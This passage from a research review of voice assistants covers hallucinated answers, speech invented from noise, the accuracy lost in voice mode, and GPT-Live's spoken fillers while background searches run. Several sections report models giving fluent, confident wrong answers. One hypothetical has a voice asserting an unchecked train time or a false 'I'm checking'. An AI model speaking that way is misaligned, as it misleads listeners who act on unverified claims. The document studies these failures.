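Both the voices and the questions had changed, so the researchers also compared 214 identical questions about passages recorded in both kinds of voice. When told to abstain, the cascade answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions with synthetic recordings and 65.9% with human ones. Qwen2-Audio's rates did not differ significantly (78.6% and 72.2%), so its earlier success owed more to the easier questions than to the voice.

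Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the cascade's decline to transcription. When people read the passages aloud, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" as "Can Balik". Perhaps a text model given a garbled name cannot tell whether a fact was missing from the recording or mangled in transcription.

These are small models, so the rates provide little evidence about the best current products. The warning about test methods applies more widely. A company that tests its assistant with a clear synthetic voice may conclude that the assistant abstains when it should, then find that it does not with real customers.

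### Detecting an invented answer before the model gives it

Telling Qwen2-Audio to abstain had worked poorly, so Nesterenko and colleagues tried to predict how often it would answer when it should abstain. They recorded the numbers it had computed after processing the audio and the question, but before it produced a word. From these numbers, a simple statistical model called a probe was fitted to make the prediction. The probe left Qwen2-Audio unchanged.

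The best version of the probe scored 0.773 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given two unanswerable questions, one that the model would answer and one that it would not, the probe would assign the higher risk to the first about 77% of the time. But the model handled only 25 of the 235 unanswerable questions properly, and the researchers chose the best of 16 versions, so the true figure may be lower.

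The probe was not used to block answers, so it did not reduce the number of invented ones, and how many refusals it would cause is unknown. The 61.7% and 11.3% refusal rates come from the abstention prompt. The probe was also fitted and tested only on unanswerable questions, so its score does not measure how many good answers it would block.

A common alternative, semantic entropy, needs no access to the model's internals. The system answers the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. If *q* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy in its simplest form is −Σ *q* log *q*. Ten matching answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. On these questions, semantic entropy scored 0.506, no better than chance. For 92% of them, Qwen2-Audio either answered in all ten runs or abstained in all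 ten, and it usually answered. Semantic entropy can't distinguish invented answers from correct ones when all ten match, because the entropy is 0 in both cases.

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five such methods on three audio models. On ordinary questions about sound, using word probabilities generally worked less well than grouping answers by meaning or asking the model whether the audio supported its answer. On tests of hallucination and unanswerable questions, the best method varied with the model and the test. A voice assistant would also have to produce several answers before speaking, while a probe needs only the computation the model has already done.

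### Words invented from noise

Models can also report speech where there is none. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 audio models recordings without intelligible speech and asked what the speaker said. For one clip of white noise, Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about a crisis in higher education. The responses were fluent and gave no sign that the models had heard only noise. The first two sound like the end of an online video, so those models may have been repeating phrases common in their training data.

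Ten of the 11 models scored below 9% on the 192 questions of this kind. These scores exaggerate how often the models invented speech, because the same example lists "I don't know" and "static" as errors, though neither invents any words. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,000 responses to HalluAudio questions and found much less hallucination than HalluAudio's own scoring did.

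Soi and colleagues also tested newer models with questions designed to provoke unsupported claims. Some questions about speech recordings contained a false premise, such as that a speaker had never named someone he had in fact named. Gemini 3.7 Flash made an unsupported claim in 9.5% of responses to questions about what these recordings contained, compared with 37.2% for the older Qwen2.5-Omni. These clips contained speech, unlike those in the noise test, but the result suggests that newer models stick more closely to what people say.

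A voice assistant could treat invented speech in a transcript as a question. If a fan or a television activates the assistant, it may answer something nobody asked. Software that checks for speech before transcribing would stop some of these errors, but it may not stop those caused by a television, which produces real speech.

### What tidying a transcript removes

Some dictation tools use a language model to clean up what the user said before sending it on. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested what this costs. They took written test questions and had a language model rewrite them as conversational speech, then as the tidied versions a dictation tool might send. They also added typing errors to the originals. Five open models answered every version:

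| Version of the question | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational speech | −7.4% |
| Conversational speech without "um" and other fillers | −7.6% |
| Prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Speech with tighter wording in the same order | −7.0% or −8.1%, depending on the rewriter |
| Speech compressed into textbook style | −24.1% |
| Typing errors | −0.9% to −5.9% |

Compression reduced average accuracy from about 59% to 45%. It sometimes changed the question, but accuracy still fell by 14.9% on questions that an automated judge considered unchanged. The compressed versions kept only 52% of the original's words and word fragments, and across all the versions, accuracy fell most in those that kept the fewest. Deleting the fillers did not help, so the problem was how the sentences were put together.

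The difference between speech and typing appeared in arithmetic and programming, where the models had to construct an answer, but not in multiple-choice questions. Extra reasoning time helped one model recover from typing errors but not from speech. Its loss on compressed questions grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. These losses are separate from the accuracy models lose in voice mode, which the next section covers.

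Hu and colleagues used no recorded speech, so their test leaves out real speech recognition errors, and they warn against applying the numbers to the strongest assistants. But rewriting is clearly risky. If someone says "fifteen, no, sorry, fifty milligrams", a tool that keeps the wrong number produces a tidy sentence with no sign of the correction. Even if it keeps the right one, the language model gets no indication that the user hesitated, which might have been a reason to confirm the number. Hu and colleagues advise that dictation tools remove as little as possible and not restructure what the user said.

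### Hearing a tone of voice without acting on it

A speech-to-speech model has no separate transcript, so it could use a trembling voice or a doubtful pause. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, found that four commercial systems rarely did. They tested OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni in simulated phone calls where a synthetic caller's tone contradicted the words:

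- An emergency dispatcher returned a dropped call, and the caller said everything was fine while crying.
- A bank officer checked a transfer of $8,400, and the caller approved it in a frightened voice.
- A recruiter asked for volunteers, and the caller agreed sarcastically.

Each of the four systems played the dispatcher, the officer and the recruiter five times. In every run, they ended the call with the crying caller and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer. They approved the frightened caller's transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

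Three of the systems could detect the emotion when asked about it directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus identified the crying, fear or sarcasm in all 20 runs for each clip, and never reported it when the same words were spoken calmly or sincerely. Detecting a tone is evidently a separate ability from using it in a decision. An assistant might therefore recognise, if asked, that a user sounds unsure about "fifteen", yet answer without checking the dose.

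Prompts helped in one scenario. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to approve a transfer based on words alone if the caller seemed to be under pressure, the systems escalated the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs and still approved most transfers from calm callers. A similar instruction kept the dispatcher on the line with the crying caller in only one of 20 runs, although the systems mentioned the distress more often.

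The words in a recording also misled the systems about accents. Speakers with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and three of the four systems usually identified the accent as coming from the country in the passage. Some cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. A designer could not rely on guesses like these to decide which users the system is likely to mishear.

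The experiment used one pair of opening clips per scenario, so it cannot show how often such failures occur in real calls. The voices were synthetic, but five human listeners all recognised the distress, fear and sarcasm. Bartelds and colleagues point out that a company reviewing only transcripts would miss these failures, because the text shows a caller saying everything is fine and a dispatcher ending the call.

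## The VERA benchmark and the accuracy lost in voice mode

A voice assistant can hear every word of a question and still answer it less accurately than the same company's text chatbot, a difference called the voice-text gap. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, tested 12 voice systems with their VERA benchmark and found an average gap of about 40 percentage points between OpenAI's text model GPT-5 and its voice model GPT-realtime. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-realtime, and much of the gap came from comparing a strong model with a weaker one. But later researchers who used the same model for text and voice still found that answers were usually less accurate when either the question or the answer was spoken.

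### How written problems became spoken ones

Lin and colleagues started with about 22,000 questions from five text benchmarks. A language model removed those that needed a diagram, were hard to pronounce, or required the listener to keep too many things in mind. Another model rewrote the rest in conversational language. An example in its instructions changes "What year was the iPhone released?" to "Do you know what year the iPhone first came out?" A synthetic voice then read the questions aloud. The researchers checked 200 of the final 2,931 by hand and found that the rewriting had preserved their meaning.

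The questions form five tracks:

- Math: 115 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition
- Web: 1,107 questions that take a long search of the web to answer
- Science: 161 graduate-level questions
- Context: 548 requests to find something in a long text, such as the second poem about nature
- Factual: 1,000 short questions of fact

The audio averaged 44 seconds for a maths problem and eight seconds for a factual question. In the Context track, the systems received only the request as audio and the long text as a document.

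GPT-4o graded a transcript of each spoken answer three times, and the majority grade was final. Its grades matched those of human graders on 97.8% of a sample of 1,000 answers.

### Results on the five tracks

The table compares GPT-5, on its low-effort setting, with GPT-realtime. The last column gives the scores of GPT-4o, an older text model:

| Track | GPT-5, text | GPT-realtime, voice | Gap (points) | GPT-4o, text |
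|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 74.8% | 6.1% | 68.7 | 10.4% |
| Web | 12.3% | 0.8% | 11.5 | 0.8% |
| Science | 42.2% | 13.0% | 29.2 | 21.7% |
| Context | 80.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 | 12.2% |
| Factual | 48.3% | 27.4% | 20.9 | 37.5% |
| Average of the tracks | 51.7% | 11.3% | 40.4 | 16.5% |

GPT-realtime scored more than half as high as GPT-5 on factual questions but only a twelfth as high in mathematics. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two models grows with the amount of reasoning a question needs. That fits most of the results, but the largest gap was in the Context track, where the task is to find the right passage in a long text. The gap in the Web track looks small only because GPT-5 also did badly there.

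Most of the other voice systems did worse than GPT-realtime. The audio version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.3%, and Amazon's Nova Sonic averaged 0.8%. The tests are hard, and few people ask a smart speaker to do competition mathematics, so the scores are a poor guide to how often voice assistants get everyday questions wrong, such as those about the weather.

### How much of the gap comes from speech

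GPT-4o averaged only 16.5% in text, about five points more than GPT-realtime did aloud. handyai, in *Model Drop*, describes OpenAI's voice models of that generation as a "speech wrapper around GPT-4o-era reasoning". If that is right, most of the 40-point gap came from comparing a newer text model with an older one, and a small part came from speech. GPT-5 and GPT-4o could also search the web, while the results list no search for GPT-realtime. This difference may have widened the gap on factual questions.

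Lin and colleagues deliberately chose strong text models. They argue that a voice model given typed questions is still built for speed, so it would be a poor guide to what text can achieve. The best text model is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to type a question or ask it aloud, but it can't show how much accuracy is lost because of speech itself. The researchers call their work a diagnosis of existing systems, not proof of a cause.

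*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in customer service. It tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with a simulated caller on 278 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice models completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. But with clean audio, the voice models nearly matched text models that answer without reasoning first.

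A model that reasons first writes out working that the user doesn't see. It can try a method, notice a contradiction and start again, and each step it writes helps it with the next. A voice model has little time for this, because a caller who hears nothing for 20 seconds may think the line has gone dead. It also can't take back words it has already spoken. Lin and colleagues compare writing to drafting and speaking to a live performance.

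### Thinking time, a stronger model and clearer speech

More time to think did not help Audio Flamingo 3, an open model with a thinking mode. When Lin and colleagues turned that mode on, the model's average wait before answering rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its score fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence against thinking time in general, because the model solved none of the maths problems in either mode, and extra time is little help to a model that lacks the skill to solve them.

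Lin and colleagues also built a cascade called LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 worked on the problem while a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned its notes into speech. LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the maths problems, nearly ten times as many as GPT-realtime but 15.7 percentage points below GPT-5's score in text. They attribute most of the loss to Llama's rewording, which introduced inconsistencies.

LiveAnswer averaged 27.0% over all five tracks, including 0.2% on Context, which the researchers suspect was due to a fault in their system. Without that track, LiveAnswer averages 33.7% and GPT-5 44.4%, so adding voice to a strong model lowered accuracy by about 11 points, rather than the 25 calculated from all five tracks. LiveAnswer also took 10.5 seconds on average to start speaking.

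The sound quality of the answers explains little of the lost accuracy. When speech recognition transcribed the voice models' replies, its word error rate ranged from 7.9% to 19.8%, and even Gemini, the clearest speaker, averaged only 10.3% accuracy on the benchmark. These figures don't measure how well the models heard the questions, although the synthetic voice that asked them was clear.

The 2026 abstract of *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* keeps the headline figures and adds that "every reasonable mitigation fails". The experiments don't support a claim this broad, because LiveAnswer recovered most of the loss in mathematics and the test of thinking time used one weak model.

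### How the wrong answers differed

Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers into 16 kinds of error. GPT-realtime and Gemini's audio model rarely trailed off or left out a final answer, and tended instead to finish smoothly with a wrong one. LiveAnswer's errors included unsupported facts 27 percentage points more often than the average system's, and contradictions 22 points more often. Moshi, an open speech-to-speech model that starts talking almost at once, often answered something other than the question, while Qwen2.5-Omni often gave no final answer.

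These differences matter for honesty because they affect whether a listener can notice an error. A listener can tell when a response goes off topic or never gives an answer. A contradiction is harder to catch by ear, and a fluent wrong answer contains no clue that it is wrong. GPT-realtime scored far higher than Moshi, but its mistakes were probably more convincing.

### Voice models since VERA

VERA's 6.1% score in mathematics came from a model from 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which the company calls its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". Developers can choose from five levels of reasoning effort, and the default is low, to keep replies quick. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports that at high effort the model scored 96.6% on Big Bench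 Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, compared with 81.4% for its predecessor.

This large improvement weakens the idea that voice models cannot reason. But people using a product on its default setting may not get the model that scored 96.6%. OpenAI's announcement also compares GPT-Realtime-2 only with the earlier voice model, so it doesn't show how far either is behind text models.

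He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested newer services, including GPT-Live and Gemini Live, in ten spoken conversations of more than 20 turns. They planted 52 questions whose right answers depended on what the user had said. For instance, the user asks which shop to go to for the items on a grocery list but has never named a shop, so the system should reply that it doesn't know. The commercial systems passed 67–88% of these checks, and the open full-duplex models 14–35%. Even the best system failed about one check in eight, sometimes by inventing a fact about the user's plans. The researchers did not run the conversations in text, so they cannot tell whether voice caused the failures.

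Running live can itself reduce a voice model's accuracy. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compares live voice models with models from the same families that process a finished recording. Gemini 3.8 Live was 21 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash at identifying cues in a speaker's voice, and the average loss across seven such pairs was 10 points. These figures don't measure how accurately the models answer questions.

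### What a spoken question costs

To measure how much accuracy a model loses with speech, researchers have to ask it the same questions in spoken and written form. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train each of four text models to understand speech, producing eight speech models. On average, the speech models scored 25% lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on written ones.

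Xiang and colleagues also typed questions to the trained speech models, which let them separate the loss into two parts. The models had become worse even at written questions, by 8.79% on average, because learning to handle sound had damaged some of the text model's abilities. Switching from written to spoken questions reduced performance by a further 16.46%, which the researchers attribute to poor alignment between speech and text.

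A language model turns each written word or fragment into a list of numbers, and it has learned from enormous amounts of text how to use them. For speech, another program cuts the sound into short slices and turns each slice into numbers of the same kind. Alignment is how closely the numbers for speech match those for the same words in writing. If the numbers for a spoken "fifteen" are close to those for the written word, the model can use what it learned about fifteen from text. Otherwise, it has to work with unfamiliar input. Differences in alignment accounted for about 75% of the variation in the gap among the models that Xiang and colleagues had trained more lightly, and 39% among the others.

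Close alignment between speech and text doesn't guarantee a good answer, however. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed written and spoken questions through the layers of four open models. In two models, the internal numbers for speech and text became similar about halfway through. But in the last layers, the models could favour the right answer to the written question and a wrong answer to the spoken one.

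The gap also depended heavily on the task. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Task | Written question | Spoken question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.0 |
| Order of adjectives | 75.2% | 72.0% | 3.2 |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 64.8% | 56.8% | 8.0 |
| Chains of truth and lies | 89.6% | 52.0% | 37.6 |

A chain of truth and lies might be: "Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cara says Ben lies. Does Cara tell the truth?" With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with this task excluded, a Qwen model did slightly better on spoken questions than on written ones. The model seems to have trouble keeping track of who said what. Telling it to list the people before answering raised its accuracy on spoken chains by 16.4 points,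 but it still scored lower than it did in text.

One likely reason is that spoken input is longer. A written name takes up one or a few tokens, but the same name in audio is spread over many slices, including slices of silence. Models give each piece of the input a weight, and Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni spread this weight over more pieces when the question was spoken. In the last layers, 90% of the weight was typically spread over nearly four times as many pieces as when the question was written.

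Shorter recordings should help if length is part of the problem. Hsu and colleagues retested 178 questions that the model had answered correctly in writing but not in speech. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of the answers, and cutting out silences corrected 68. But accuracy over the whole test rose by only about two points, so the changes must have made some correct answers wrong.

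Training data may matter as well. Models learn from far more worked-out reasoning in text than in speech, and Hsu and colleagues think this could explain their results, but nobody can confirm it without training models on matched data. There is more direct evidence that facts learned through text don't automatically carry over to speech. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) describes a model that was taught 14,267 facts through text. It then gave the exact answer to 92% of typed questions about them, but to only 15% of the same questions spoken by a synthetic voice. An assistant updated this way could answer a typed question about last week's news correctly and still get it wrong when the question is spoken.

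Speech can also help. When the answer depended on stress, pauses or emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with the text alone, although the format of its answers accounted for some of the difference.

### What a spoken answer costs

In those experiments the question changed form. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, kept the spoken question the same and changed the reply. Their main model, Step-Audio 2 mini, can either answer in text only or write text and produce speech together. When it speaks, it alternates between a few words of text and the codes for a stretch of sound. Tan and colleagues scored the text in both cases:

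| Test | Text-only reply | Text written while speaking | Gap (points) | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions, short answers | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning questions, told to reason | 58.6% | 39.6% | 19.0 | 5.8 |
| Spoken maths | 75.32% | 32.45% | 42.87 | 16.26 |
| School maths problems read aloud | 69.22% | 39.50% | 29.72 | 13.04 |

Speaking the answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the reasoning questions, which people had recorded. Instructions to reason step by step, the usual remedy for hard questions, helped the text-only replies a little but made the spoken ones much worse, so the gap grew to 19.0 points.

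The codes for sound are a plausible cause. A language model generates each word based on everything it has produced so far. In a text-only reply, its reasoning is continuous prose, much like the text it learned from, but in a spoken reply, long runs of sound codes interrupt the reasoning. Longer reasoning has more of these interruptions. Baichuan-Audio, another model with the same design, had smaller gaps of 10 to 12 points in mathematics.

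A speaking model also has more to learn than a writing model. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* that it has to predict voice, timing and background sound as well as words. They trained small models on matched data, and those that produced text alongside speech were much more coherent than those that produced speech alone.

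Tan and colleagues' figures may not apply to every voice assistant. In a Thinker–Talker design like Qwen3-Omni's, the Thinker produces only text, so no sound codes interrupt its reasoning. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their voice models to show whether sound codes interrupt the reasoning in them.

### Training that narrows the gap

Tan and colleagues reduced the gap by training the model to match its own text-only predictions. Suppose that, partway through a spoken answer, the model has said "twelve times four is" and gives "forty-eight" a probability of 40%. A copy of the model in text-only mode, given the same words without the sound codes, might give "forty-eight" 90%. Training then pushes the speaking model's probability towards 90%. Doing this over about 28,000 prompts cut the gap in spoken maths from 42.87 to 16.26 points. Training the model on good text-only answers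 instead hardly changed the gap.

The gains were smaller in speech. Tan and colleagues transcribed what the model said aloud and found that its accuracy in spoken maths had risen from 28.67% to 36.16%, while the text written alongside was now right 58.92% of the time. Spoken answers to the school maths problems did not improve. Transcription may account for some of the difference between speech and text. Even so, a company that checked only the model's text would overestimate how often listeners hear a right answer, and an on-screen transcript might not match the voice.

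Other researchers change how the model receives the question. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) give the language model a transcript of the question and a numerical summary of how the person said it, then train it to answer as the original text model would. The gap was 0.7 points on ordinary multiple-choice tests and 5.0 points on mathematics, compared with 3.1 and 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni. The design keeps some information about tone that a plain cascade discards, but it depends on an accurate transcript, and Cui and colleagues tested only written replies.

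In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. The model receives a larger reward when its reasoning about a spoken question resembles its reasoning about the same question in writing.

### Trust learned in writing

People learn how far to trust an assistant by using it. Someone who has typed questions to a chatbot for a year will have a rough idea of which kinds it gets wrong. If the voice mode has the same name, they have little reason to judge it separately, and they can't tell from the sound of an answer that a weaker model produced it. Even a well-publicised upgrade may not reach the product they use. According to handyai, ChatGPT's voice mode did not get GPT-Realtime-2 when that model came out.

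VERA's factual questions give an idea of the size of the mistake. GPT-5 got about half of them right in writing. A user who had learned to expect that accuracy would have been overconfident by about 20 percentage points with GPT-realtime, which was right 27.4% of the time. Listeners in the Yoursearch experiments also found false answers more credible than readers did, which would add to the error.

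An assistant's own hedging can go wrong in the same way if a developer sets the cut-offs for phrases such as "I think" by checking only written answers. Qwen2.5-Omni got about 90% of written questions about chains of truth and lies right, so it would answer them with little hedging. It would use the same firm wording aloud, where its answers amount to guesses. The written cut-offs would work well for questions about directions, where the gap between written and spoken accuracy was zero. A general notice that voice mode is less accurate would therefore warn people too much about some questions and far too little about others. Developers need to check spoken answers separately for each kind of question.

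It is unknown whether voice models already sound less sure when they are less accurate. Lin, Ray, Xiang, Hsu, Tan and their colleagues all measured how often the models answered correctly, but not how confidently. VERA's accuracy scores count both "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as failures. A voice model could score 6.1% in mathematics and still be honest if it said each time that it was probably wrong.

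Results from text models suggest that a voice model's stated confidence is unlikely to fall by itself to match its lower accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered only 16–29% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. If voice models behave the same way, most of their drop in accuracy will add to their overconfidence.

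*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted written answers by how strongly the model had worded them and counted how many in each group were right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while for two Llama models the wording made no significant difference. The same count would work on transcripts of VERA's spoken answers, but listeners would also have to rate the recordings, since a transcript of "it's probably twelve" doesn't show whether the voice sounded doubtful or cheerful.

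## GPT-Live and the pressure to speak before checking

Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) cites research that found people usually start to reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops talking. That is too little time to work out a hard answer, so people prepare their replies while still listening. A voice assistant that has to look something up needs much longer. GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT's voice, can keep talking while it waits, but anything it says during that time comes before the check is finished.

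### How long a voice can stay silent

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, review older research on how long people will wait for a computer. A delay of more than about a second starts to interrupt a user's flow of thought, a pause of about four seconds can disrupt a dialogue, and attention drifts after about ten. A model that reasons before it answers can take 20 seconds on a demanding request. A voice assistant speaking at 150 words a minute would need 50 words to fill that wait.

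Agora, which sells networking for voice products, timed ChatGPT's voice modes the day after GPT-Live came out. Its engineers played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times per condition, and measured the silence before each reply began. GPT-Live typically took about 1.1 seconds and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, about 1.3. Consistency improved more than typical speed did. Nine in ten GPT-Live replies began within about 1.2 seconds, while one in ten from Advanced Voice Mode took more than 2.3.

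However, the first sound may only be "let me check that". Agora proposes timing when the acknowledgment starts, when the real answer starts, and when the answer ends. It measured only the first of these, on one phone and one account, so its figures don't show how long people wait for a fact that needs a web search.

OpenAI's engineers designed GPT-Live around keeping the conversation going. Justin Uberti, the company's head of realtime AI, sums up the principle as "the voice must flow" in InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026). Only the audio handling and the voice model run on the live path. Searches, tools and the stronger background model run separately, so a slow search can't freeze the conversation. But this separation also means users can hear a claim before a search has confirmed it.

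### From a GPT-4o-era voice to GPT-6 in the background

In April 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on "a much older, much weaker model" than its users might expect. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which Willison (2026) took as a sign that the model was from the GPT-4o era. He thought this was "non-obvious to many people", because it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest. He had no survey data on how many users knew. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, about an earlier update, had warned readers that voice used a different model from typed chats, which could by then use GPT-5.1.

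GPT-Live replaced that model on 8 July. It handled the conversation itself and delegated harder questions to GPT-5.5. At the launch, OpenAI said more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so fewer people hear spoken answers, and OpenAI did not say how many.

In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons between conversations of five to ten minutes. On GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at high reasoning effort, compared with 45.3% for its predecessor. At that setting GPT-5.5 Thinking works in the background, so much of the improvement probably comes from the background model rather than the voice. Users who choose the Instant setting get the faster GPT-5.5 Instant, as does everyone on the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini,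 the default for free users. These results measure how pleasant the conversation was and whether the final answer was right, but not what the voice said while it was waiting.

Willison had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because the model was too weak for brainstorming. After a few weeks with a preview of GPT-Live, he called it "very impressive".

Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that on 23 September OpenAI connected voice to its three GPT-6 models, Astra (the most capable), Sol (medium) and Luna (small). GPT-Live still does the talking while these models work in the background, according to Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，ChatGPT能“开口干活”了*. The same update gave voice users access to their email and calendar, but they have to tap a button on the screen to send an email, and a spoken "yes" does not count. Factual claims require no such confirmation, and a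 listener can act on a wrong one as soon as they hear it.

Other companies can build on GPT-Live. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published on 10 September, explains that the model can delegate to whichever models and tools a developer pairs it with. In its guide to delegation, OpenAI suggests starting with Luna and trying Sol for more complex tasks. Two products could therefore sound identical but delegate to very different models, so a version of Willison's complaint applies here too.

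### One delegated question, second by second

Suppose a traveller asks, "When's the last train to York tonight?" GPT-Live has learned from its training data that the last train normally leaves at 10:40. Tonight, because of engineering work, it leaves at 9:52. The first sound comes after 1.1 seconds, as in Agora's tests, and the search is assumed to take eight seconds in all:

| Time | What happens |
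|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The traveller stops talking |
| 1.1 seconds | The voice starts to reply |
| 2.7 seconds | A four-word acknowledgment ends |
| 2.7 to 8 seconds | The background model searches while the voice stays silent or keeps talking |
| 8 seconds | The background model returns the 9:52 departure |
| About 9 seconds | The voice starts to give the real answer |

The voice could fill the gap in several ways, and they are not equally honest:

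| What the voice says | What the traveller learns from it | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mm-hm." | The assistant heard something | Yes |
| "I'm checking tonight's trains." | A search is under way | Only if it is |
| "It's normally 10:40, but I'm checking tonight's." | The usual time, and that tonight may differ | Yes, if the usual time is well supported |
| "I've got the timetable here." | A result has arrived | Not before it has |
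| "It's at 10:40." | Tonight's train leaves at 10:40 | No, because the time is an unchecked memory |

The template in OpenAI's prompting guide rules out the last of these. It instructs GPT-Live to request background work before giving an answer that depends on it, and adds "Do not guess the result while waiting." The guide also warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has started. GPT-Live requests work by producing a special marker, and it can say the sentence without producing the marker, which would leave the traveller waiting for a search that had not started.

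Some of this wording can come from the application instead. When a developer runs the background model, the system can automatically prompt an acknowledgment after GPT-Live asks for help, though the developer can cancel it and leave silence. OpenAI recommends matching every spoken update to the verified state of the task, so GPT-Live should say "You're booked for Thursday" only after the booking has succeeded. One OpenAI sample prompt tells a coding assistant to say "Okay, looking it up" and then stay silent until the result arrives. In a more talkative version, the assistant gives short updates but may not invent progress.

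Prompts can't guarantee that the model will stay silent, and OpenAI tells developers who need that guarantee to control the audio playback themselves. During a long wait, neutral filler such as "I'm checking" sounds odd after the third repetition, so a model that has learned to keep a conversation lively may be more likely to offer a fact before it has finished checking.

The provisional answer is the hardest case. Suppose 1,000 travellers ask about a last train, and the usual time is right for 900 of them. Those 900 get their answer about seven seconds sooner. The other 100 hear a time that is wrong for tonight, and if five of them hang up before the correction, they may miss the train. Saving seven seconds hardly justifies that risk. A provisional answer would be reasonable for the name of an actor in a film, since little depends on it.

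GPT-Live can also make listening sounds such as "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is still talking. These show attention, but "yeah" also means agreement. If the traveller says "so the last one's at 10:40, and I've got time for dinner" and hears "yeah" in the middle, the assistant seems to have confirmed a time it has not checked. OpenAI's sample prompt for a fractions tutor deals with this by asking for listening cues that are "neutral about whether the answer is correct". The same rule would suit any assistant that people use for facts.

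### Taking back a spoken claim

If the voice has already said 10:40, it needs more words to correct the mistake. "The last train is at 9:52" is true, but the traveller has to notice the conflict and work out which time to believe. "I told you 10:40, but that's wrong. Tonight it's 9:52" takes about four seconds and makes clear which time is right. It also makes the product look a little bad, so a designer might prefer the first wording, which sounds smoother.

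The correction may never reach the traveller. OpenAI points out that an interruption can cut off the spoken answer even if the background work finishes, and advises developers to test the two separately. Its *Managing GPT-Live sessions* suggests tracking the transcript, the audio played and the background work separately, so that a screen can show what is still running. That would help only if the traveller still has the phone out.

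A developer could partly automate corrections. The application receives a running transcript of what GPT-Live says and can send it new instructions during the conversation. A program could compare each spoken claim with the background result and, if they conflict, instruct GPT-Live to say which claim was wrong and withdraw it. OpenAI describes the same method for guardrails, where a program monitors the transcript and steers the conversation away from a blocked request.

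ChatGPT has similar safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. These checks look for unsafe content, not for claims that a search has contradicted, but they show that a system can stop a spoken answer partway through.

### Thinking while listening and thinking while speaking

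A model can also shorten the wait by starting to reason before the user has finished the question. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, trained Moshi, an open full-duplex model, to do this. They first taught it to write out its reasoning silently before it spoke, which made it 2.4 times as accurate on average. This added a delay, so they then taught it to start reasoning earlier.

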